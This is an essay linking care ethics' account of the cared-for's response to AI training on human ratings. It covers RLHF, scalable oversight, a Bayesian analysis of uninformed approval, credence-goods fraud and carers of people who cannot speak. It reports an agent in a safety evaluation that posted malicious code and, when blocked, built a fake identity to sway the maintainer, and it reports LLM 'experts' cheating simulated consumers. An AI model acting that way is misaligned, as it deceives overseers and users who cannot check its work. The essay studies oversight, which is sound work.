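# The Cared-For's Response as Feedback When People Cannot Judge the Care They Receive

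## The cared-for's response and human feedback to AI

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from people's dependence on one another and the work of meeting their needs. Care ethicists usually describe a carer and a cared-for, and several say that the cared-for's response shows whether the care worked and lets the carer correct it. For example, an infant may settle or keep crying, and a pupil may ask a better question or stare out of the window. This check works only if the cared-for can tell, at least roughly, good care from bad. Doctors, teachers and guardians have long faced versions of the problem of checking care that its recipients cannot judge. Developers of artificial intelligence now face one too, because they use people's ratings to correct systems that do more and more work the raters could not check.

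Most histories of care ethics, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, begin with the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the early 1980s. Gilligan had studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scale of moral development ranked reasoning from universal principles highest. Girls scored lower than boys on it. Gilligan replied that attention to particular relationships was a different but equally legitimate way of reasoning about right and wrong. Noddings built a moral theory around a similar kind of attention. Later writers disagree about whether care is a practice, a virtue or a motive, but most are wary of any ethics that begins with general rules and prefer to ask how well an act meets the needs of the particular person being cared for.

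### Three accounts of the response

In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) gives the strictest account, in which a caring relation between W and X exists if and only if W cares for X and X recognises that W does. To care, W must pay close and receptive attention to X (engrossment), and W's energy must begin to flow towards X's ends instead of W's own (motivational displacement). X has only to receive the care honestly, without hiding from it or denying it. A mother may therefore do all that anyone could ask and still not be in a caring relation with her son, because he does not feel her care. Noddings accepts this result but adds that the mother need not be at fault. She compares caring to teaching, which on one old view has not happened until somebody learns.

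The recognition can be slight, and Noddings (2012), in *The caring relation in teaching*, does not ask for gratitude. A pupil shows that he has received the care by smiling, nodding, asking a further question or returning to a project with new energy. An infant can do nearly as much. But infants and pupils mostly recognise an attitude. In Noddings's 1984 account, the cared-for looks for a sign that the carer has regard for him and is not just going through the motions. She cited older studies in which accepting and rejecting parents followed much the same child-rearing practices while their children behaved differently, and took this as partial support for the idea that the attitude comes across by itself. That may be true, but a patient can be right that her doctor is attentive and have no idea whether the doctor has prescribed the right drug. Those studies give no evidence that people who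 can sense a carer's attitude can also judge the treatment.

*Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), an excerpt from the political theorist Joan Tronto's 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, ties the response to the results of care instead. Tronto and Berenice Fisher had defined care broadly, as "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'", and had divided it into four phases. "Caring about" is noticing a need, "taking care of" is assuming responsibility for it, and "care-giving" is the hands-on work. In the last phase, "care-receiving", the object of care responds. Her examples include a piano that is back in tune, a sick person whose condition improves, and hungry children who look well again once they have eaten. Tronto calls this phase "the only way to know that caring needs have actually been met".

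Tronto argues that until the person receiving care responds, carers are working from their own idea of the need, which may be mistaken. They can also identify the need correctly and meet it badly. Tronto imagines a volunteer who brings a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility. Feeding her would be quicker, and the next client is waiting, but the woman may prefer to feed herself. A volunteer who ignored her reaction would consider the visit a success.

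Tronto's condition cannot be the one in *Caring*, because a piano cannot recognise care. In *Degrees of Care*, Bennett (2023) calls the stricter condition the recognition claim, which holds that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises A's actions as caring. Bennett argues that Tronto does not hold this claim, because her four phases describe an ideal against which people can measure care. On this reading, care that the recipient receives badly is worse care, but still care. Bennett also quotes a later book by Tronto (2013), which accepts that the recipient sometimes cannot respond and that other people present may be able to assess how well the care worked. This is a large concession, because it lets the judgement of care pass from the cared-for to a proxy judge, meaning a person, panel or machine that assesses the care on the dependent's behalf.

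Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher who writes on cognitive disability and whose daughter Sesha is disabled, is closer to Noddings. In a 2016 interview, Potma's *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, she explained that care is not care until the other person takes it up as care. She speaks of "uptake" and avoids saying that people "receive" care, because "receive" makes them sound passive. Uptake varies with the recipient's condition. An unconscious patient's body can take up care even though the patient cannot do so consciously. When care involves someone's subjectivity, uptake means that the person in some way endorses what the carer does. Kittay uses this requirement to distinguish care from maternalism, in which the carer already knows what is good for the other and acts on it.

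Kittay (2014) explains the requirement in *The Completion of Care* by treating "care" as an achievement verb. Gilbert Ryle had distinguished words for tasks from words for achievements. A doctor may treat a patient all week, but has cured the patient only if the patient is well again. Kittay holds that caring, like curing, depends on the result. In one of her examples, which Bennett retells, a person kindly waters a plant from a nearby glass of clear liquid, but the liquid is vinegar and the plant dies. Most people would hesitate to say that the plant had received care, whatever the intention. Bennett rejects this standard for human beings. Engster (2026) also rejects it in *Does Care Need Completing?*, because he finds it unreliable for telling good care from bad.

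Kittay also argues that if care needs uptake, people are obliged to receive it graciously when the carer offers it in good faith and with the requisite competence. A recipient who cannot assess competence cannot tell when this obligation applies. If they accept all care graciously to be safe, the carer learns very little from their response about whether the care is good.

### Completing, informing and sustaining

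These accounts do not distinguish between several functions of a response. In a 2002 passage that Bennett quotes, Noddings names all of them within two sentences, saying that responses complete the episode of care, let the carer monitor her efforts, and provide the reward intrinsic to caring. The first function is part of the definition of care, since it determines whether the episode counts as care at all. The second gives the carer evidence of how things went, so she can change what she does. The third sustains the carer's own strength. Noddings describes mothers whose infants cannot respond normally, and teachers whose students do not respond, as worn down by a flow of energy that nothing replenishes.

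In ordinary life, the cared-for's response both encourages the carer and informs her, which is probably why care ethicists seldom separate these functions. Noddings describes a mother whose two children come home late for dinner on different evenings. One sees the worry in her face, apologises and tells her about his marvellous afternoon. The other apologises and explains about the traffic. The mother feels drawn to the first child, who has cheered her up and also told her what he enjoys and what he is trying to do, so that she can help him with it more easily.

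A response can sustain the carer while misinforming her, and *Caring* contains a case. A cared-for who does not feel cared for may respond as if he did, interpreting each of the carer's actions in its best light. Noddings calls this ethical heroism and admires it. His response may well keep the carer going, but it misleads her into thinking that her care is reaching him. A complaint, by contrast, may exhaust the carer but tell her exactly what to change.

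The cared-for's response can check the carer's work only through the information it provides. Whether unrecognised kindness counts as care and how carers keep going without thanks are separate questions. A response is informative if it is more likely after good care than after bad, or the reverse. If a patient thanks every doctor in the same warm words, the thanks should not change any doctor's mind about the treatment. Bennett finds in Tronto's account three things that a carer might learn from a response: whether the care met the need, how well it did so, and whether new needs have come up. When a baby stops crying after a feed, the carer can tell that the baby is no longer hungry, but not whether the milk contains enough iron.

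Care ethicists never assumed that the cared-for had to know as much as the carer. Noddings quotes the philosopher Martin Buber telling the therapist Carl Rogers that the therapist sees the client, while the client "cannot, by far, cannot see you". She says something similar of teaching, where the student sees the subject only as the teacher presents it. The cared-for's response still corrects the carer, because the cared-for knows things that the carer does not, such as where it hurts, whether the explanation made sense, and what he was hoping for. The more the quality of the care depends on facts the cared-for cannot know, the less reliably his response corrects the carer.

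### Ratings as responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common method for training AI systems to produce outputs that people rate highly. The system writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks which is better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage because training requires more answers than people could read and score. Developers don't have to define a good answer, but the method depends on raters being able to recognize one.

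It is reasonable to assume that people can judge a recipe or a short letter. The assumption is much weaker for ten thousand lines of computer code with one hidden flaw, or for financial advice whose results will take twenty years to appear. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided, in the hope that supervision can keep up as the systems grow more capable. For example, a second AI system might search the code for errors and show the rater the suspicious lines. Another method breaks a long piece of work into parts that a person can check one at a time. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Most of these methods leave the judgment to the person and try to give them better information, much as a hospital might give a patient a second doctor to explain what the first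 one is doing.

Training an AI system on human ratings resembles care fairly closely. The system's answer corresponds to the care, and the rating corresponds to the cared-for's response, which follows the care and could show how it went. Training is the correction that this response makes possible. If raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones that look good, training moves the system towards answers that look good, whether or not they are good. A nurse who learned her work entirely from patients' smiles would have much the same problem.

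The correspondence between human feedback and the cared-for's response is loose in places, most obviously in who responds. In Tronto's account, the cared-for responds to care they have received themselves, such as a meal they have eaten. Raters are often paid strangers who score a queue of examples under the developer's guidelines and will never live with the consequences of the advice they score. A paid rater is better described as a proxy judge, and the reward model, which imitates the raters, as a proxy for a proxy. Some developers also collect ratings from the people who use their systems, and these are much more like a cared-for's response.

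Care ethicists would also object to the mechanism. In *Caring*, Noddings says the carer meets the cared-for as a subject and must not treat him as a "data source", a term that fairly describes a rater. In a passage reprinted in the textbook chapter *Feminist Ethics*, she also calls it nonsense to say that a mother who answers her infant's cry "reinforces" the crying. The mother receives the infant's feeling and works with him, whereas a person who thinks about reinforcement is already trying to manipulate someone. In RLHF the people who receive the answers reinforce the system that gives them, but the difference between reinforcing behaviour and receiving a feeling still matters. A good carer asks why the child pushed the spoon away, while training moves the system towards higher scores whether or not anything in it represents the rater's reason. Ratings are therefore a poorer kind of response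 than the one care ethicists had in mind, but both kinds share a weakness, because even a carer who asks for the reason depends on the child having noticed what was wrong.

People who helped build the current methods doubt that ratings will be enough. Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, hosted the lectures. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two described RLHF as a temporary band-aid, and that Hinton asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a much more intelligent system. He compared it to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater.

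Christiano's example suggests that the adult may try to influence the child's judgement. Field reports that an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second identity, posed as an ordinary user and tried to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The maintainer was a skilled adult working in their own field. A system that can shape the impressions its judge relies on can get the same approval for bad work as for good work.

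Hinton's five-year-old can judge some of the care they receive. The child knows when they are hungry, in pain or afraid, and will often say so. The child cannot judge a dose of medicine or the management of an inheritance, but in most families does not have to, because relatives, teachers and doctors watch the adult, and because most parents want their children to do well. People who depend on an AI system more capable than any of them would have no comparably capable people to watch it for them. They would have to build the outside check themselves, or find some reason other than their own approval of the system's work to trust its concern for them.

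## What approval and complaint show about care

According to the recognition claim, the recipient's recognition determines whether an act was care. This is a problem because recipients can approve of bad help and fail to notice good help. A dentist might fill a healthy tooth, and the patient might thank him for catching the decay early. A nurse might turn an unconscious patient every two hours to prevent pressure sores, and the patient might never learn of it. If the recognition claim is true, the dentist has cared for his patient and the nurse has not.

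### The dispute over recognition

A defender of the claim can try to exclude the dentist by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "recognise". Nobody can recognise a friend who is not there, so perhaps the patient has only mistaken bad treatment for care. But the patient cannot tell whether he has recognised care or made this mistake, so his thanks are a fallible sign that he received any care at all. Noddings excludes a cheating dentist more directly, because she also requires that the carer really does care. However, that condition concerns the carer's attention and motives, so a dentist who sincerely believes in early fillings satisfies it, and the needless filling then counts as care.

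The nurse's case is closer to one Bennett imagines, in which doctors cure a coma patient's pneumonia but the patient stays in the coma. Bennett uses the case against Kittay's comparison of caring with curing, because the doctors cured a patient who knew nothing about it. The comparison may show that care needs a result, but it does not show that the recipient has to notice it.

Kittay told Potma that an unconscious body can take up care. On that view, nursing an unconscious patient can still count as care, but "uptake" here means something very different from recognition. Unbroken skin and clear lungs are outcomes of the care, and someone other than the patient has to examine them. They are probably better evidence about the nursing than the patient's thanks would be, since a patient may thank a nurse just to spare the nurse's feelings.

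Bennett thinks people commonly spare a carer's feelings. Noddings admires this but, as Bennett points out, gives the carer no way to detect it. Noddings also accepts responses ranging from open acknowledgement to "a general glow of well-being", and Bennett cannot see which behaviour Noddings would rule out. A carer will find it hard to use such loose signs to improve.

Bennett therefore drops recognition as a requirement and treats care as a matter of degree. An action that passes some threshold is care, and beyond that it may be good care or "optimal" care, meaning the best outcome the carer could have brought about in the circumstances. He does not deny that recognition matters, but he objects that an all-or-nothing test conflates "care" with "good care", and so ends the discussion of a badly received act just when the carer could learn from it. He leaves the question of how to assess the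 degrees for another occasion.

Noddings answered part of this long before Bennett wrote. The philosopher Michael Slote treats care as a virtue of the carer. In her reply to him, *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999), Noddings distinguished this virtue from the caring relation. A carer may earn full moral credit for heroic efforts and still have to admit that the relation is not a caring one. Her example is a school where the pupils complain that nobody cares, although their teachers, when asked, turn out to care deeply. She suggests calling this a "no-fault failure". Saying "Well, we cared" is not enough, and the teachers have to work out what makes care so difficult there.

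That seems a sensible way to treat a complaint. The pupils are in a good position to know whether they feel cared for, so their complaint shows that something is wrong, though the cause still has to be found. They are much less able to judge whether the school is teaching them the right mathematics.

Kittay's best argument is still the example of a plant killed by a well-meant dose of vinegar, because kindness alone did not make the act care. Bennett objects with an example from Stephanie Collins, another care ethicist, in which two people each drive an injured dog to the vet. One arrives in time, but the other is held up by traffic and arrives five minutes too late. It seems odd to think less of the second driver. Kittay can accept some of this, because she allows that a person whose efforts nobody takes up may deserve praise for altruism, heroism or good-heartedness, though not as a carer.

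If care is an achievement, people can be wrong about whether they have achieved it. Bennett quotes Gilbert Ryle's remark that people can usually say what they are trying to do "without research", but may need research to find out whether they have done it. A man who is pleased to have found his keys may discover at the front door that they are someone else's. Similarly, a carer and a cared-for may both believe that care has taken place when it has not.

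This helps Kittay with the vinegar example, which supports a condition about results, but it does not help her with recognition. A plant cannot judge the person watering it, and this one would have died even if it could have felt grateful. Bennett makes a different objection, that people, unlike plants, can benefit from the intention alone. He cites Kittay's own observation that someone may recognise a carer's sincere effort while knowing that it will not meet her needs, and may still gain from feeling that the carer wants to care for her. The woman Kittay describes can distinguish the carer's attitude from the treatment, which the dentist's patient could not do.

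What a response can prove depends on which of these views is right. If sincere recognition is enough to make an action care, then sincere approval settles whether it was care, but not whether the tooth needed filling. Kittay treats uptake as necessary but not sufficient. On her view, a refusal shows that there has been no care, or none yet, since she allows that thanks may come later. An acceptance leaves open whether the person is any better off. On Bennett's view, approval and complaint are both evidence of how good the care was, and their strength depends on how well the recipient can judge that kind of care. Even if Noddings is right about the meaning of "care", a carer who wants to do better next time has to treat responses in roughly Bennett's way, because the carer needs to know whether the tooth needed filling.

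### How far a response should change the carer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence as a number. It says how confident the carer should be that an act was good once the recipient has approved of it:

P(good | approval) = P(approval | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(approval | good) × P(good) + P(approval | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose that P(good), the share of all acts of care that are good, is 80%, and that P(approval | good), the share of good acts that a competent recipient approves of, is 90%. Suppose the recipient also approves of 20% of bad acts. After an approval, the chance that the act was good is (0.90 × 0.80) ÷ (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20), or 0.72 ÷ 0.76, which is about 95%. The recipient complains about the other 10% of good acts and 80% of bad ones, so after a complaint about an act, the chance that it was good is 0.08 ÷ 0.24, or about 33%.

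If 800 of a carer's 1,000 acts of care are good and 200 are bad, and the recipient approves of 720 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones, then 720 of the 760 approvals are deserved. Of the 240 complaints, 160 concern bad care. A complaint therefore lowers the probability that an act was good from 80% to about 33%, which gives the carer good reason to look again at what she did.

Suppose the recipient can barely tell good care from bad, and approves of 85% of good acts and 80% of bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 acts are good, the recipient approves of 680 good acts and 160 bad ones, so an approved act has an 81% chance of being good (680 ÷ 840). An act that draws a complaint still has a 75% chance of being good (120 ÷ 160). A carer who would change course only when the care was probably bad would never do so, whatever this recipient said.

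In the third case, which is worse, somebody makes the bad care look attractive, so that it wins approval 95% of the time, while good care still wins it 85% of the time. The chance that an act was good is now 680 ÷ 870, or 78%, after an approval, and 120 ÷ 130, or 92%, after a complaint. Approval is now slight evidence that the care was bad, and a complaint is evidence that it was good, because most of the few people who complain received good care that looked less appealing.

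| Recipient | Approves of good care | Approves of bad care | Approves overall | Chance care was good after approval | Chance care was good after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 20% | 76% | 95% | 33% |
| Weak | 85% | 80% | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Weak, and bad care looks attractive | 85% | 95% | 87% | 78% | 92% |

The overall approval rate rises from 76% to 84% to 87% as approval becomes less informative to the carer. All three carers give good care 80% of the time, so a manager who compared their satisfaction scores would wrongly conclude that the quality of their care differed.

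A carer can also err by misjudging the recipient. If she mistakes the recipient in the last row for a competent one, she will be 95% confident that her care was good after an approval, when she should be 78% confident, and 33% confident after a complaint, when she should be 92% confident. As a result, she will continue bad care that appeals to the recipient and give up good care that doesn't. To avoid this, she needs to know the two approval rates, which she can learn only from acts whose quality she has established in some other way.

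Asking more people helps less than one might expect. If 80% of acts are good, the odds that an act was good are 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, P(approval | good) ÷ P(approval | bad). For the competent recipient, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, which raises the odds to 18 to 1. For the weak recipient, it is 0.85 ÷ 0.80, or 1.0625, which raises them only to 4.25 to 1. If several weak recipients judge the same care independently, their ratios multiply, so matching one approval from the competent recipient takes about 25 approvals from weak ones (log 4.5 ÷ log 1.0625).

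Even that is generous, because 25 such people would all approve less than 2% of the time when the care is good. Each complaint multiplies the odds that the care is good by 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75, which cancels nearly five approvals. Good care would normally bring 85 approvals for every 15 complaints, and at that rate it takes about 180 recipients to shift the odds as far as one competent person's approval.

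Independence is also a large assumption. If all 25 recipients go by the doctor's confident manner, they will all approve or all complain. Once one approves, the other 24 will too, so the chance that the care was good stays at 81%.

When recipients share the same errors, further approvals can even cancel the little evidence that the first one gave. Suppose that 70% of acts, good and bad alike, look so attractive that everybody approves. For the other 30%, people judge independently, and approve half the time if the care was good and a third of the time if it was bad. Each recipient still approves of 85% of good acts and 80% of bad ones. But if 25 recipients in a row approve, the act was almost certainly one of the attractive ones. Approval of those acts is no evidence of good care, so the chance that the act was good falls back to 80%. Similarly, a million ratings don't help a developer if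 every rater likes the same confident tone.

### Four things a recipient may be unable to do

A recipient may judge care badly because he cannot see its outcome, tell whether the care caused that outcome, compare the care with the alternatives, or judge it by standards it has not shaped. In Joan Tronto's example of the hurried volunteer, the woman who would rather feed herself can do all four. She knows what happened to her meal, who did it, and what she would have preferred.

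Some outcomes of care are invisible or arrive late. Most patients cannot feel their blood pressure fall, and a man who pays a lawyer to draft his will does not live to see whether it holds up. People in this position have to judge their care by something else. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI systems, found that most reported no check before acting on it. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other users to evaluate the advice. The rest found the advice credible because of its form, though some may have checked it without saying so. The study also raises a concern that the trust which keeps people going through a distressing dispute may make them examine the advice less closely.

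In other cases the recipient sees the outcome clearly but is wrong about the cause. Most colds go away by themselves, but the patient credits whatever he was taking. Patients can just as easily blame good care for a bad outcome. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may start to hurt later, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something. These errors win approval for useless care and bring complaints about good care, which moves the two approval rates closer together.

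The same article gives two examples of people failing to compare a result with what would have happened without the service. New brake shoes work just as well when a garage replaces the old ones too early as when the old ones were faulty, and a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily recovers like any other. Both customers are right that things are fine now and about who did the work, but they do not know that things would have been fine without it. Paying closer attention would not help, because there is nothing further for them to notice.

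Lastly, care may change what the recipient wants from it. A pupil whose teacher has taught him that history is a list of dates will be pleased to get more dates. He could know everything about the lessons and still approve of them.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge after use

Economists have studied the failure to compare for half a century. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers cannot tell even after using them. The term extended Phillip Nelson's earlier classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) illustrate with everyday purchases in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before buying them, and learn what a wine is like by drinking it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics,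 and Computer Specialists* that customers of credence goods still worry after they have paid the bill.

The seller of a credence good usually both diagnoses and treats the problem, and can cheat in three ways. Over-treatment is an expensive remedy for a small problem, under-treatment is a cheap remedy that doesn't solve a large one, and overcharging is billing for more than the seller provided. Customers often discover under-treatment because the problem is still there, but over-treatment is much harder to detect because the problem is gone.

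Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured how often dentists recommend unnecessary treatment. They sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen dentists in Switzerland. He had a patch of decay that had not got through the enamel. Under Swiss dental guidelines it should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Each dentist examined him, looked at the same X-ray and gave him a recommendation with a cost estimate. Fifty of them, or 28%, recommended treatment he did not need, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. These dentists each proposed between one and six fillings, and between them they named 13 different teeth.

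The researchers could count the bad recommendations only because they knew the right answer beforehand. An ordinary patient would have had the fillings, found that his teeth did not hurt, and probably been satisfied. The study did not measure satisfaction, since the test patient never had the treatment, and it did not cover under-treatment, because the researchers would have had to deny care to someone who needed it. But it shows how common bad advice can be in a service whose customers are unlikely to detect it.

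The paper also reports that each extra day's wait for the next appointment reduced the chance of a needless recommendation by more than a percentage point, probably because dentists with free appointments have more reason to fill them. Most patients would count a quick appointment in a dentist's favour, so they may even be drawn to the dentists who are more likely to recommend needless treatment.

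Seeming better informed did not help the patient much. On some visits he told the dentist he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists would comment on it, but the rate of over-treatment did not change significantly. Gottschalk and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in Chinese hospitals, where students complained of flu-like symptoms. When the students told the doctor they had heard about the misuse of antibiotics, the share who received a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. A patient can learn a general rule about antibiotics and flu in advance because it applies to nearly everyone, but whether a tooth needs a filling depends on the particular tooth.

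Customers who suggest the wrong cause of a fault can pay more than those who suggest none. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, took laptops with a slightly loosened memory module to repair shops in several German cities. Fixing the fault requires only pushing the module back into place. Customers who suggested no cause paid 38 euros on average. Those who correctly suggested that the memory might be the problem paid 45 euros, which was not significantly more. Those who wrongly suggested the main board paid 67 euros, excluding one bill for 450 euros. Nearly every shop got the laptop working, so a customer who judged by the result would have been equally content with almost all of them.

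This makes the second part of their study surprising. They took the same fault to 58 shops in Berlin and compared the bills with the shops' online ratings. The better-rated half charged an average of 43.48 euros and the worse-rated half 59.52 euros for the same successful repair. Customers could not have known that they were paying too much for a loose module. An analysis of the written reviews suggests that customers judged the shops mainly by whether the staff were friendly and the repair had worked. Apparently the shops that treated people pleasantly also tended to charge them fairly, so ratings based on friendliness and successful repairs carried some information about whether the price was fair.

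Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets*, found something similar in the laboratory. In a market where consumers could not evaluate everything they had bought, public five-star ratings significantly improved outcomes, about as much as consumers' own past experience with the expert did. Approval from people who cannot judge the most important part of a service is therefore informative as long as the quality of the parts they can judge is correlated with the quality of the rest.

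That connection does not always hold. The review site Yelp uses software to set aside reviews it considers less reliable, and these made up most of the Yelp reviews of the Berlin shops. Among them, positive reviews were associated with higher prices. Kerschbamer and colleagues suspect that some were fake or were favours the shops had arranged. Approval in these reviews was therefore a misleading sign of good care, as it is in the last row of the table.

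AI agents do not yet seem to be better at this than human customers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, play both sides of a simulated credence goods market. Four experts competed for four consumers, each of whom was equally likely to have a large problem or a small one. The experts could diagnose the problem perfectly, then chose between a cheap treatment that solved only small problems and an expensive one that solved both, and set the bill. The longer games lasted 16 rounds, and the consumers learned their own payoff after each one.

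The consumers paid attention to how low the prices were and ignored which treatment those prices made more profitable for the expert. Experts who had no instructions, or were told to pursue their own interest, kept cheating to the end. Letting consumers recognise experts from one round to the next made little difference. It often reduced under-treatment slightly and increased over-treatment, which would make sense if experts were avoiding only the faults that consumers could notice. But overcharging also tended to fall a little, which does not fit that explanation.

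Changing what the experts cared about had a much larger effect. When Erlei and Meub instructed them to dislike unequal payoffs, or to value everyone's total gain, the experts rarely cheated, although their consumers were no better at judging them. The experts who disliked inequality almost never under-treated anyone, but they over-treated considerably more.

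## Dependents who cannot speak, and those who judge for them

Infants cannot say anything about their care, and neither can many people with severe cognitive disabilities, advanced dementia or brain injuries. Their carers still correct themselves every day, either by observing how the person's face, voice and body respond to the care or by asking someone else to judge it.

### Signs that need no understanding

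Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that people can receive care without understanding it, just as they breathed oxygen for most of history without knowing what it was. They imagine an infant who knows almost nothing. She has no concept of her mother or of herself, but she is often hungry, frightened or sleepy, and she learns that when she screams, a face tends to appear and the discomfort goes away. Her carer could still learn from her crying, because it depends on how she feels, not on what she thinks of the carer, and she never stops crying to spare anyone's feelings.

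Thomas and colleagues think that real infants understand more than this. In one of their studies, infants aged eight to ten months watched a puppet share an orange slice with one woman and pass a ball back and forth with another. When the puppet then cried, the infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, as if they expected her to help. They did not do this when a different puppet cried. In another study, a small animated character touched and danced with a large character and with another small one. When it cried, the infants looked first and longest at the large one, but when a large character cried, they had no consistent expectation about who would respond. The researchers conclude that infants expect care within close relationships, and expect the more capable party to give it. The orange-slice result is preliminary, and nearly all the infants studied in this field come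 from the United States, Canada or Europe. Where an infant looks is also weak evidence that it has a concept of care.

If the conclusion is right, an infant could notice that nobody has come when somebody should have, but its sense of when somebody should come may depend on the care it has already had. In an earlier study that Thomas and colleagues describe, a small oval made a crying noise and a large oval failed to approach it. This surprised infants who were securely attached to their parents and infants whose parents were more responsive. Infants with insecure attachments made different predictions. An infant who has had little comfort may therefore not miss it. Infants who can learn that screaming brings a face can presumably also learn that it brings nobody, so a quiet baby is not always well cared for.

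Kittay's daughter Sesha does not speak, but she can show her carers more than an infant can. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) describes her at 40 as a sparkling woman who cannot read, write, walk unaided or do anything for herself without help, and who loves music, bathing, good food and people. Kittay told Potma about a time when Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get her to do exercises her therapist had said she needed. Sesha took no interest and seemed inattentive, but when Peggy followed her eyes, she saw that Sesha was watching a leaf fall. Kittay used the lesson, "Not my way, your way, Sesha", as a chapter heading in one of her books.

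Peggy could see from Sesha's eyes that she was interested in the leaf at that moment and not in the exercises. Peggy could wait until the leaf had landed, or try the exercises in some other way. Sesha's eyes were good evidence about what Kittay calls uptake, but not about whether the exercises would do her any good, which was a matter for the therapist.

Nurses who look after people with advanced dementia can read such signs more formally with the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) scale. A nurse watches the patient for a few minutes and scores breathing, sounds such as moaning, facial expression, body language, and how easily a voice or touch consoles the patient. Each of the five items gets 0, 1 or 2 points, so the total runs from 0 to 10. A patient who moans, grimaces and pushes the nurse away will score high even if she doesn't know that she is ill or what the nurse is trying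 to do. If the score falls after the nurse gives her a painkiller, that is some evidence that the painkiller worked.

A frightened patient may score much like one in pain on the scale, so the nurse still has to find the cause. And because the scale measures visible distress, anything that suppresses it will improve the score, including a dangerously large dose of a sedative.

Quiet residents' needs can be missed even when nobody has sedated them. For *Caring over computing*, Arets, Perugia and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 15 professionals from three organisations that provide residential dementia care. Residents often express unmet social needs through their behaviour, which staff interpret using what they have learned about each person from everyday contact. The staff used digital technology for social contact mostly in response to behaviour they had observed. A resident who shouts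 is therefore likely to get that kind of help sooner than one who sits silently, who may be content, tired or in despair.

### When no sign comes

Some people with severe brain injuries can follow an instruction in their minds but cannot move to show it, a condition called cognitive motor dissociation. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it in patients at six research centres. They asked patients to imagine actions, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG) or both. Of 241 patients who had shown no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity.

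About half of those 60 had shown another sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, so doctors had not considered all of them unconscious. The sample was also not representative, since the patients with long-standing injuries had all survived and reached a specialised research centre. The rate varied between centres from 2% to 45%. Even so, the result makes it very hard to treat the lack of a response as proof that a patient is unaware.

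A blank scan doesn't prove that a patient can't follow commands. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who did follow commands or speak at the bedside, and only 43 (38%) responded on the scans. The tasks demand several minutes of concentration, and the researchers had set strict criteria to avoid false positives. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 unresponsive patients could follow commands, and that the scans detected 38% of those who could and never gave a false positive. About 23 patients would respond, which is close to what Bodien and colleagues found among unresponsive patients. Of the other 77, about 37 could still follow commands, so a blank scan would lower the chance only from 60% to 48%. The true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands may be much smaller than 60%, because nobody knows whether the scans miss them as often as they miss patients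 who respond at the bedside.

In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for neurological patients, describes a patient who failed an imagined-movement test in an fMRI scanner. The patient later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

Hawkins argues that carers should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever the scans show, because treating a conscious person as absent is a worse mistake than the reverse. She wants doctors to seriously consider pain relief for all of these patients, though she accepts that it may conflict with keeping them alert for rehabilitation. Bodily signs such as grimaces and tears do not settle the matter, since many doctors regard them as reflexes in these patients. Hawkins's presumption is a sensible way to act without feedback, but a carer who gives pain relief on this basis may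 never find out whether it helped.

### Facilitated communication

Families of people who cannot speak understandably hope that their relatives have something to say and only need a way to say it. In the early 1990s, many thought facilitated communication provided that way. In this method, a disabled person points to letters on a keyboard or board while a helper, the facilitator, usually supports the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder. People who had never spoken seemed to produce whole sentences. Carers who had relied on glances and moans could now apparently read what these people thought of their medication, their homes and those looking after them.

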